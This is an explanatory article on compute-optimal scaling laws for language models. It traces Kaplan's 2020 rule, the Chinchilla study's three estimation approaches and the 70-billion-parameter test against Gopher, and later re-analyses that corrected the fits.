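# Chinchilla compute-optimal scaling laws and the attempts to replicate them

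## The problem of splitting a training budget, and Kaplan's first answer

Compute-optimal scaling laws are empirical formulas for dividing a fixed amount of computation between the size of a language model and the amount of text it trains on. The best known is named after Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained in 2022 to test it. As the compute budget grows, the Chinchilla rule increases model size and training text at about the same rate, which in practice means about 20 tokens per parameter. It replaced a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, which put most of any extra computation into larger models. Other groups have since tried to replicate both results and explain why they disagreed.

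A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its size, N, is the number of parameters it has, which are the values that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens it trains on. The loss, L, measures how badly the model predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. The loss of Microsoft and NVIDIA's model MT-NLG fell from 3.15 after the first billion training tokens to 1.85 at the end of training, according to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022). This means that the typical probability it assigned to the right token rose from about 4% to about 16%.

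Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. The usual estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations in total. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. Together they take 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the estimate is about 3.15 × 10^23 operations.

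The budget fixes the product of N and D but not their individual values. With 6 × 10^21 operations, a developer could train a 1-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, a 10-billion-parameter model on 100 billion, or a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 billion. A model that is too small lacks capacity, and one that is too large is trained on too little text. The problem is to find the N and D that minimise L(N,D) subject to 6ND = C.

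Researchers solve the problem at small budgets, where they can afford many training runs, and extrapolate. The extrapolation assumes power laws, relations of the form y = k × x^p. Since log y = log k + p × log x, a power law is a straight line with slope p on logarithmic axes, and multiplying x by ten always multiplies y by 10^p. For a compute budget C, the best model size is N ∝ C^a and the best number of tokens is D ∝ C^b, with a + b = 1 because the product of N and D must be proportional to C. A small error in the slope becomes a very large error in the recommended model size when the line is extended across several orders of magnitude.

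### Kaplan's exponents and the models that followed

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The team arrived at a = 0.73 for model size and b = 0.27 for data, and concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." They reasoned that larger models learn more from each token, so it is more efficient to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levels off, at about 10% above the final value.

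For a tenfold larger budget, these exponents make the model 10^0.73 ≈ 5.4 times larger and the text 10^0.27 ≈ 1.9 times longer. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) give Kaplan's factors as 5.5 and 1.8. They found instead that model and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. For a thousandfold larger budget, Kaplan's rule gives a model about 155 times larger and 6.5 times as much text, while equal scaling increases both about 32 times.

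Developers followed Kaplan's 2020 advice. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, cites Kaplan's analysis as the reason for training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". DeepMind's Gopher, described in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), and MT-NLG had even more parameters per training token.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
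|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (DeepMind, 2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG (Microsoft and NVIDIA, 2022) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

Model size tripled in this period while the amount of text did not grow, which is more extreme than even Kaplan's exponents imply. A shortage of text was not the reason, at least at DeepMind, because Gopher's 300 billion tokens were 12.8% of the dataset its developers had assembled.

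Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that their law must eventually fail, because with enough compute it predicts a lower loss than so little text could support. They estimated that this would happen at around 9 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten. MT-NLG used 8.6 × 10^23 by the 6ND count.

### The first explanation: learning-rate schedules

At each training step, the model processes a batch of tokens, and an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of these adjustments. Developers vary it over the run according to a schedule. It rises from near zero during a warmup, because large early adjustments can destabilise an untrained model, and later decays so that the model can settle. Gopher's learning rate rose for 1,500 steps and then fell tenfold along a cosine curve.

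Kaplan and colleagues used one learning-rate schedule for nearly all their training runs, a warmup of 3,000 steps followed by a cosine decay to zero. The full schedule covered about 131 billion tokens. To estimate what a model would achieve with less text, they used its loss partway through the run. But at 10 billion tokens, the learning rate on this schedule has barely begun to fall. A run planned to end there would have finished its decay and reached a lower loss. Mid-run losses therefore make short training look worse than it is.

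Hoffmann and colleagues thought this bias had contributed to Kaplan's result. They showed that the loss is clearly worse when the cosine schedule is more than 25% longer than the training run. They thought model size had also contributed, since many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of their own had more than 500 million. They saw a slight curve in the relation between compute and the best achievable loss, so a line fitted to small models extrapolates differently from one fitted to large models.

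The schedule argument is incomplete because Hoffmann and colleagues did not show that a mismatched schedule moves the optimum. A mismatch raises the loss, but if the increase is similar for every model size at a given budget, the same model size still has the lowest loss.

### Correcting Kaplan's set-up step by step

In 2024 Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this directly in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They rebuilt Kaplan's experiment with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two web-text datasets, and then changed one thing after another. The table gives the exponent a after each change and the model size the fitted line recommends for Chinchilla's budget.

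| Set-up | a, RefinedWeb | a, OpenWebText2 | Recommended size at Chinchilla's budget (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.835 | 0.864 | about 3 trillion |
| Last-layer compute included | 0.706 | 0.699 | 787 billion |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.602 | 0.603 | 292 billion |
| Cosine decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 183 billion |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 77 billion |

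The starting value is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's runs gave an exponent of 0.88 before adjustment. Most of those runs used the same large batch size, about 524,000 tokens, which wastes compute on small models. Kaplan and colleagues estimated the compute that smaller batches would have needed, and this lowered the exponent to 0.73.

The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of both N and C. In the reproduction, the omission understates N by about 10% for the largest models and about 90% for the smallest. Because the undercount is greatest for small models, the left end of the line drops and the slope steepens.

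Warmup also distorts the low-budget end of the line. Kaplan's warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. A 5-million-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter needs only 100 million tokens, so its training would end before the warmup did. At low budgets the apparent optimum shifts towards more text, because a model has to get through the warmup to learn properly. Once budgets are large enough for that, the best number of tokens grows slowly, and nearly all of the increase in budget seems to go to model size. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of model parameters.

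The next row of the table tests Hoffmann's hypothesis. Giving every run a decay of the right length moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. In the last row, the exponent reaches 0.50 even with a constant learning rate and no decay. Decay lowers the loss, and by more at larger budgets, but it has little effect on where the optimum lies.

Tuning the optimizer separately for each model size closed the remaining gap. The tuned settings were the learning rate, the batch size, and how much the optimizer smooths its estimates over time. With Kaplan's batch size, the best small models train for only a few hundred steps. After tuning, the smallest model used batches of about 41,000 tokens. *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (2026) reports a compatible result from two small training tasks, one on images and one on text, where the base learning rate mattered much more than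 the schedule's exact shape once the schedule had both warmup and decay.

Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on models trained at 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio, which could favour the answer they found, though they checked for this and judged the effect small. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) object that each fit rests on only 16 training runs and on losses interpolated between checkpoints. And because the changes accumulate down the table, the share of the total difference attributed to each one depends partly on their order. Still, the two datasets agree closely at every step, and noise is unlikely to explain a drop in the recommended size from 3 trillion parameters to 77 billion, close to Chinchilla's 70 billion.

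### How leaving out embeddings bends the line

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar diagnosis mostly with algebra. They focus on the embedding table, which stores d numbers for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary and so holds v × d parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left these parameters out of their model sizes because models of different depths then fell on a single trend.

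The rest of the model grows much faster than the table. It holds about 12 × (number of layers) × d^2 parameters, and if depth grows in proportion to d, that is proportional to d^3. The embedding table therefore grows only as the cube root of the rest. Writing M for the parameters outside the table, Pearce and Song fitted this relation to the models in Hoffmann's study:

N = M + 47,491 × M^(1/3)

At M = 1 million, the table holds more than 80% of all parameters. At 10 million it holds about half, and at 1 billion less than 5%.

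Suppose equal scaling is true, so that D grows in proportion to N. In very small models, nearly all of N is the embedding table, so N and D both grow as M^(1/3). Compute without embeddings is 6 × M × D, which then grows as M^(4/3), so M grows as compute to the power 3/4. A researcher who counts only M will therefore measure an exponent of 0.75 for these models, although the exponent for total parameters is 0.5. In very large models, the embedding table is negligible and the exponent for M returns to 0.5. The relation between M and compute is therefore a curve, and a straight line fitted to Kaplan's range of sizes reflects its steep part.

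To estimate the effect of leaving out embeddings, Pearce and Song used the loss formula fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues to simulate 20 models across Kaplan's range, and counted parameters as Kaplan had. The exponent was 0.74 with Hoffmann's published constants and 0.78 with those from a later re-fit. They also trained five tiny models, of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and counting the same runs without embeddings gave 0.74. Using several cosine schedules of different lengths for each model, instead of one, raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had expected this change to lower it.

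### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Both groups identify the uncounted parameters as the largest single cause, and both find that getting the exponent right doesn't require careful learning-rate decay. One group points to the last layer and the other to the embedding table, but each holds v × d parameters, and in many models, probably including Kaplan's, they are the same table. Both groups also found that tuning matters. In Pearce and Song's experiments, using a single untuned learning rate for all models gave an exponent of 0.58 instead of 0.49.

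Pearce and Song disagree with Porian and colleagues about how much Kaplan's way of counting explains. Pearce and Song set out to explain the adjusted figure of 0.73, and they find that counting alone accounts for the whole rise to that figure and slightly more. Porian and colleagues attribute well under half of the gap between 0.84 and 0.50 to counting, and nearly a third to warmup, which Pearce and Song did not identify as a cause. When Porian and colleagues kept the tuned optimizer but restored both Kaplan's way of counting and his warmup, they got 0.717, so in their account both are needed to produce 0.73. Part of the disagreement may come from the range of model sizes, since Pearce and Song's simulation goes down to models of 790 parameters, where the embedding table makes up almost the whole model. Porian and colleagues have stronger evidence for the size of each effect, because they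 trained real models with about a thousand times the compute of Pearce and Song's experiments. Pearce and Song's algebra better explains why miscounting steepens the line.

Kaplan's raw data is not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can settle the matter using the original runs. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the runs by Porian and colleagues in its place. Counting also remains a problem. Li and colleagues found that 15 of the papers they surveyed do not describe how they counted parameters or training compute. How parameters are counted matters much less for larger models. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recounted the parameters in Hoffmann's study in several ways, and the estimates hardly changed.

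## How the three Chinchilla estimates work, and the 70-billion-parameter test

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They used 50 model configurations and trained many of them several times with different amounts of text. The text came from MassiveText, the collection of web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia articles that DeepMind had used for Gopher. No run came close to using the whole collection, so little text was repeated during training, and training loss was a fair estimate of loss on unseen text.

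The team estimated the optimum in three ways. Approaches 1 and 2 find the best model size directly from measured losses, while Approach 3 fits a formula for the loss and finds its minimum by calculus. The three are not fully independent, because Approach 3 reuses the runs of the other two and all the runs share an architecture and a training set-up. A flaw in the set-up would affect every estimate.

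### Approach 1: the lowest points of the training curves

For Approach 1, the team trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, with learning-rate schedules of different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. They then smoothed and interpolated each run's curve of loss against the compute used so far.

They then picked 1,500 compute levels, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. At each level they found the curve with the lowest loss and noted the size of that model and the number of tokens it had seen. A straight line through these points on logarithmic axes gave a = 0.50 for model size and b = 0.50 for tokens. (The 1,500 points carry less information than their number suggests, since neighbouring points often come from the same run.)

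Like Kaplan's analysis, this method uses losses from partway through training. But each model size was trained with four schedule lengths, so a run that had nearly finished its learning-rate decay was usually available. Every point selected as the lowest loss for a given amount of compute fell in the last 15% of its run.

The team also checked the result directly at 10^21 operations. At that budget, Kaplan's rule gives an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters and Approach 1 gives 2.86 billion. They trained one model close to each size, and the smaller one had the lower final loss.

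### Approach 2: IsoFLOP curves

Approach 2 uses only the final loss of each run. The team fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations and trained models of many sizes at each one, matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of the run. Within each budget, larger models trained on fewer tokens.

Plotting final loss against model size for one budget gives an IsoFLOP curve. It is shaped like a valley, with models that are too small on the left and models with too little text on the right. To locate the bottom, the team fitted a parabola in the logarithm of model size:

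L = u(log N)^2 + v log N + w

The parabola's lowest point is at log N = −v/(2u). A line through the nine optimal sizes, one for each budget, on logarithmic axes gave a = 0.49 and b = 0.51. When the team repeated the fit on random subsets of the data, the middle 80% of the estimates of a ran from 0.46 to 0.53. They also repeated the experiment on two other datasets, with four budgets each, and found a = 0.50 on C4, a collection of web text, and a = 0.53 on computer code from GitHub.

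Approach 2 needs no complicated fitting and has become perhaps the most popular of the three. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, list Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among its users. But the parabola is only an approximation. Any smooth curve resembles a parabola near its minimum, but an IsoFLOP curve is usually steeper on one side, and Czech and colleagues found that this can shift the estimated optimum.

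### Approach 3: a formula for the loss

For Approach 3 the team assumed that the loss has this form:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, which is above zero because several different words could often reasonably come next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and it would remain even with unlimited training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The formula treats these two losses as separate, so more text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one.

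The team looked for the five constants that brought the predicted losses closest to the measured ones. They compared logarithms of the losses and used the Huber loss, a measure of error that gives large misses less weight than squared error does, so that a few odd runs could not dominate the fit. A search of this kind can get stuck on a poor solution, so they started it from a grid of 4,500 combinations of starting values and kept the best result:

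L(N,D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the model-size term is 0.05 and the text term is 0.25. According to the formula, even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would have lowered the loss by only 0.05, so most of the avoidable loss came from the shortage of text.

### Deriving the optimum from the formula

For a fixed budget, D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves a function of N alone:

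L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that condition by N gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side is how fast the loss falls when parameters increase by a small percentage, and the right side is how fast it rises when tokens decrease by the same percentage. The two sides are equal at the optimum, so moving compute between parameters and tokens gains nothing. For Gopher, the right side is about four times the left, which means the model was much too large.

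Replacing D with C/(6N) once more and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The allocation exponents are therefore a = β/(α+β) and b = α/(α+β).

The exponent for model size has β, the exponent for text, in its numerator because the two loss terms stay in a fixed proportion along the optimum. If one term shrinks more slowly as its input grows, that input must grow faster to maintain the proportion. With the fitted values, halving the model-size term takes 2^(1/0.34) ≈ 7.7 times as many parameters, while halving the text term takes 2^(1/0.28) ≈ 11.9 times as many tokens. The optimal number of tokens therefore grows somewhat faster than the optimal number of parameters.

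The rounded constants give a = 0.28/0.62 ≈ 0.45. Hoffmann and colleagues published a = 0.46 and b = 0.54, and the small difference is probably due to rounding.

### From the exponents to 20 tokens per parameter

The exponents describe how fast N and D grow but not the ratio between them, which also depends on the height of the fitted lines. The table gives the optimal tokens per parameter at four model sizes, calculated from the token counts that Hoffmann and colleagues published for each approach.

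| Approach | a | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion | 67 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training curves | 0.50 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 21 |
| 2. IsoFLOP curves | 0.49 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 |
| 3. Loss formula | 0.46 | 27 | 41 | 61 | 94 |

The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter matches the first row and most of the second. The ratio can stay constant only if a and b are equal. Schaeffer and colleagues, who refitted the loss formula to the Chinchilla data with later code, also got a ratio of about 20. It fell by only about one token per parameter or less for each tenfold increase in compute.

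With D = 20N, the budget becomes C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N^2, so the best model size is the square root of C/120. Gopher's developers put its training compute at 5.76 × 10^23 operations. Dividing by 120 gives 4.8 × 10^21, and the square root is about 69 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of that size would train on about 1.4 trillion tokens.

The same rule applies to PaLM, a Google model released shortly after Chinchilla, with 540 billion parameters and 768 billion training tokens. In a summary for DeepMind's website, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (2022), the Chinchilla team estimated that PaLM's compute budget would have been better spent on 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens.

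Approach 3 fits this rule poorly. Its exponent differs from the others by only 0.03 to 0.04, but its estimate of the text needed to train a trillion-parameter model is more than four times Approach 1's. For Gopher's compute budget, its optimal model has 40 billion parameters and could be trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap to curvature in the data. When they fitted separate lines to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of the compute range, they found that the optimal model size grew more slowly at high compute. The loss formula fitted the low-compute runs worst, so the Huber loss gave them less weight and the high-compute runs had the most influence on the fit. Later re-analyses found problems in the fit itself.

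If the curvature is real, a straight line overestimates the best model size for large budgets, so even the Chinchilla rule would make the biggest models too big. The team left the question to future work. No Approach 2 run used more than 3 × 10^21 operations, so applying that approach's line to Gopher's budget means extrapolating by a factor of almost 200.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

The three approaches put the best model for Gopher's compute budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the upper end and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It has the same 80 layers as Gopher, but each layer is half as wide. The team treated Chinchilla's budget as equal to Gopher's, though Chinchilla used about 17% more compute by the 6ND count. The loss formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and the extra compute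 explains only about a tenth of that difference.

Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of English text and code. The team gave more weight to question-answering and reasoning tasks, because Chinchilla had trained on over four times as much text as Gopher and was therefore more likely to have trained on some of the Pile's test passages.

| Benchmark | Content | Chinchilla | Gopher |
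|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench | 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h | Reading comprehension | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| Natural Questions | Factual questions answered from memory | 35.5% | 28.2% |
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| HellaSwag | Everyday common sense | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 81.8% | 81.8% |

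The MMLU score was also higher than the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023. The gains were large in reading and factual recall, but small or absent on some tests of common sense.

On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four: college mathematics (32% against 37%), econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. It also did worse on four BIG-bench tasks. The largest drops were in detecting dark humour (66% against 83%) and interpreting ambiguous headlines (48% against 64%), and the other two tasks were mathematical induction and logical arguments. These results are weak evidence that the smaller model reasoned worse, even though mathematics and logic appear in both lists. Chinchilla beat Gopher in elementary mathematics, high-school mathematics and abstract algebra, and the gap in college mathematics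 is only five questions out of 100.

Chinchilla also needs much less memory and compute to run. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token read or written, so a model with a quarter of the parameters uses about a quarter of the compute.

### Limits of the comparison

The test compared only two large training runs, Gopher and Chinchilla, and the team ran nothing at intermediate scales. The result is good evidence that Gopher was too large, but it cannot show exactly where the optimum lies. According to the published formula, the 40-billion-parameter model that Approach 3 favours would have had a lower loss than Chinchilla, but by less than 0.01. Chinchilla's success is therefore consistent with all three approaches, although their estimates of how many tokens each parameter needs differ by a factor of almost three.

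Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than model size and the amount of training text. The Chinchilla team replaced Gopher's optimizer, Adam, with a variant called AdamW and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In tests on a 680-million-parameter model, this set-up was clearly better than Gopher's. The team also adjusted the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which they found particularly helpful for mathematics and chemistry. They changed the data mix slightly, raising the share of books from 27% to 30% and lowering the share of web pages from 48% to 45%. They did not retrain Gopher with these changes, so nobody knows how much of Chinchilla's lead they account for. The small-scale experiments are cleaner evidence about how to divide compute between model size and training data, because models of different sizes shared one set-up.

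The results also apply only to text that is mostly new to the model. The runs behind the three estimates all used less than one full pass over the data. Chinchilla went through the main web collection 1.24 times, Wikipedia 3.4 times, and everything else less than once. In the loss formula, every token counts equally, and the experiments did not test whether this holds for repeated text. This matters for larger models because, by Approach 1, a trillion-parameter model needs about 21 trillion tokens.

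### How much compute the new allocation saves

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much less compute training needs under the Chinchilla law than under Kaplan's. For a range of compute budgets, the team calculated the lowest loss possible under Kaplan's law, then the compute needed to reach that loss under the Chinchilla law as Hoffmann's team had published it. The change reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models on the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and by a factor of 4 for models on the scale of PaLM. Epoch AI's summary of the research, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, equates the new law with 8 to 16 months of progress in training methods.

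The two laws in this calculation come from different text and different tokenizers, so their losses are not quite comparable. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, avoided this problem by using the published Chinchilla formula to calculate the loss for both allocations. They found a 3.7-fold saving at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a budget roughly 200 times smaller than PaLM's. The saving grows with the budget because the allocations the two rules recommend differ more.

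These savings are relative to a developer who followed Kaplan's rule exactly, which Gundlach and colleagues note is uncertain for many models. For Gopher's actual split, the formula predicts a loss that an optimally divided budget about a quarter as large would have reached. But all these figures depend on the published constants from Approach 3, which favours small models more than the other two approaches. That makes large models trained on little text look worse, so the true saving is probably smaller.

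## What re-analyses of the Chinchilla fits found

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for Approach 3 were wrong, which explains most of the disagreement between that approach and the other two. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the loss formula to data from the same runs. Their fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann's team had used for Chinchilla.

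### Recovering the data from a figure

The replication team, at the research institute Epoch AI, took the data from a figure in Hoffmann's paper. The figure shows each training run as a dot, with training compute on the horizontal axis, model size on the vertical axis, and loss indicated by colour. The file stores the dots as shapes with exact coordinates and colours, so the team could read these values instead of measuring an image. They used the axis labels to convert positions into compute and model size, and the number of tokens follows from C = 6ND. The colour scale has 256 shades for losses between 2 and 5, which limits the accuracy of each loss to about 0.01.

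This gave them 245 of the more than 400 runs. They left five out of the main fit. These five used about 10^19 operations and fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and for unclear reasons their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute.

Dropping the points a formula fits worst can make it look better than it is, so the team also fitted all 245 runs. The estimates of the constants became much less certain, and β rose to 0.45. But *a* stayed at 0.51, and the best ratio was 25.6 tokens per parameter, still far below the ratio the original constants imply.

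### Two fits to the same runs

Hoffmann's paper gives rounded constants, but Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise values in the comments of the paper's source file. The table compares these more precise values with the refit.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
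| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

Only E and β differ significantly between the original fit and the refit when the constants are compared individually. B is five times larger in the refit, but the data determine it poorly because increases in B and β partly cancel out.

The two formulas predict similar losses for many of the runs but divide the loss differently between their terms. At 100 billion tokens, E and the text term add up to 2.00 with the original constants and 2.01 with the refitted ones, but the text term contributes 0.30 in the original and 0.20 in the refit. The original formula therefore overstates how much additional text would reduce the loss, and the error matters most when developers extrapolate to large budgets.

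### Rounding and early stopping

The first fault was that Hoffmann's team rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because β is an exponent on a very large number, this small change makes the text term about 13% larger at 100 billion tokens and adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss.

Besiroglu and colleagues compared the fits by log-likelihood, where higher is better. It was 562 for the rounded constants, 838 for the unrounded ones and 880 for the refit. Rounding therefore accounts for most of the gap between the rounded constants and the refit, but the remainder is far too large to be due to chance (p ≈ 10^-16).

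That gap comes from the search for the five constants. The optimizer that adjusts them stops when further adjustments bring less improvement than a fixed threshold. Hoffmann's team averaged the Huber losses over all runs instead of summing them, which made every improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the search stopped before it had found the best values. Czech and colleagues explain that this kind of search is prone to stopping before it has settled A and B, because changes in them hardly affect the error near the optimum.

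Early stopping also made the result look far too certain. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to refit the formula thousands of times, each time to a random sample of the runs, with repeats allowed. The spread of the estimates shows how much the result depends on which runs are in the data. In Hoffmann's analysis, each search stopped close to where it had started, so the estimates hardly varied, and the team reported an interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455.

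Besiroglu and colleagues got an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times as wide as Hoffmann's. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so matching Hoffmann's interval would take 50^2 = 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000 instead of 240. After the first version of the replication appeared, Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, confirmed that averaging the losses had caused both the poor fit and the narrow intervals.

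### What the corrected constants recommend

The table applies the formula for the optimum to Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 operations.

| Constants | Best model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Original, unrounded | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refit | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

Rounding worsened the fit more than early stopping did, but early stopping distorted the recommendation more. The refit recommends a model size almost exactly equal to the 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann's team chose for Chinchilla. The team had attributed the gap between Approach 3 and the other approaches to curvature in the data. The refit closes the gap without assuming curvature, though it does not rule curvature out.

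The refit also implies that Gopher wasted less compute than the original fit suggested. It predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, a difference about half as large as in the original fit. A model with the optimal balance of parameters and training tokens would need about 43% of Gopher's compute to match its loss, compared with about a quarter under the original fit.

Many people had relied on the published constants. Besiroglu and colleagues list examples in a summary for Epoch AI: studies of inference costs and carbon emissions, a popular blog post about running out of training text, and several of Epoch AI's own analyses.

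Even the corrected fit leaves a lot of uncertainty at large budgets. At 10^26 operations, Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with the data. That covers everything from a 2-trillion-parameter model trained on 8 trillion tokens to a 650-billion-parameter model trained on 26 trillion. A wrong choice wastes less compute than this range suggests, because the loss changes slowly near the optimum. If the refitted constants were exactly right, training at 4 tokens per parameter would waste about 16% of the compute and training at 40 would waste about 7%, though even 7% is a lot of money at that scale.

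### Errors in the model sizes

The replication also contained an error. A blog post from April 2024, Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling*, describes a second attempt to extract the data, this time directly from the PDF. The compute values matched those in the replication, but the model sizes differed by about 10%. The figure's vertical axis has no tick marks, so Besiroglu and colleagues had used the middle of each printed label to locate its value on the axis, but had misjudged the height of the text. The spacing of their labels was inconsistent with a logarithmic axis.

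Correcting the sizes moved each constant by about one standard error or less. E fell from 1.82 to 1.80 and α from 0.35 to 0.33, while β stayed at 0.37, still about four standard errors above Hoffmann's value. The mistake does not affect the replication's main conclusion.

The model sizes in Hoffmann's paper are also ambiguous. The paper lists the sizes of 50 models and dimensions such as the number and width of their layers. Schaeffer and colleagues recalculated the sizes from the dimensions with the standard formula, and every result differed from the listed size. The average difference was 7.4% and the largest was 15.2%. When they changed one coefficient in the formula from 4 to 5, the results matched 44 of the 50 listed sizes. They could not tell which sizes Hoffmann's team had used for the fits, but the best ratio was close to 20 tokens per parameter with all three sets of sizes.

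They then introduced errors on purpose to see what it would take to change the result:

- **The same percentage error in every size.** The fit compensates by changing A, and the exponents stay about the same. The recommended ratio shifts, but it still does not change with compute.
- **The same number of parameters added to or subtracted from every model.** This matters more, because it distorts small models much more than large ones. Changes of up to 40 million parameters, almost the size of the smallest model, moved α between 0.20 and 0.48. With the refitted β, a would range from 0.65 to 0.43. Kaplan's omission of the embedding table had a similar effect.
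- **An error that grows or shrinks steadily with model size.** This also makes the best ratio rise or fall with compute.
- **Random errors.** These mainly make the estimates less certain, though they also raise the recommended ratio.

The ambiguity in Hoffmann and colleagues' model sizes is probably harmless because it shifts the sizes by something closer to a uniform percentage than to a fixed number of parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues used the replication's fitting code and changed only the model sizes, so their analysis tests one possible weakness and does not independently measure the optimum.

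### Why a parabola can miss the optimum

Approach 2 avoids the loss formula, but its parabolas can introduce errors of their own. Let x be the natural logarithm of N divided by the optimal N, so that x = 0 at the optimum. With compute fixed, the loss formula becomes

L = E + P × e^(−αx) + Q × e^(βx)

where P and Q are the sizes of the parameter term and the text term at the optimum. Models that are too small lie to the left of zero, where the P term grows, and models that are too large lie to the right, where the Q term grows. The optimum condition is αP = βQ, so if α = β, then P = Q and the curve is symmetric. If α is larger than β, the loss rises faster on the left. A parabola has to be symmetric, so the best-fitting one has its lowest point too far to the right, and the estimated model is too large.

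Czech and colleagues showed that this shift depends on α, β and the range of model sizes tested, but not on the compute budget. It multiplies every estimated optimum by the same factor, so the fitted exponent *a* is correct but the line's intercept is wrong. With Hoffmann's published exponents, the error is only about 4% if the models range from one-sixteenth to 16 times the optimal size, and 0.3% if they range from half to double.

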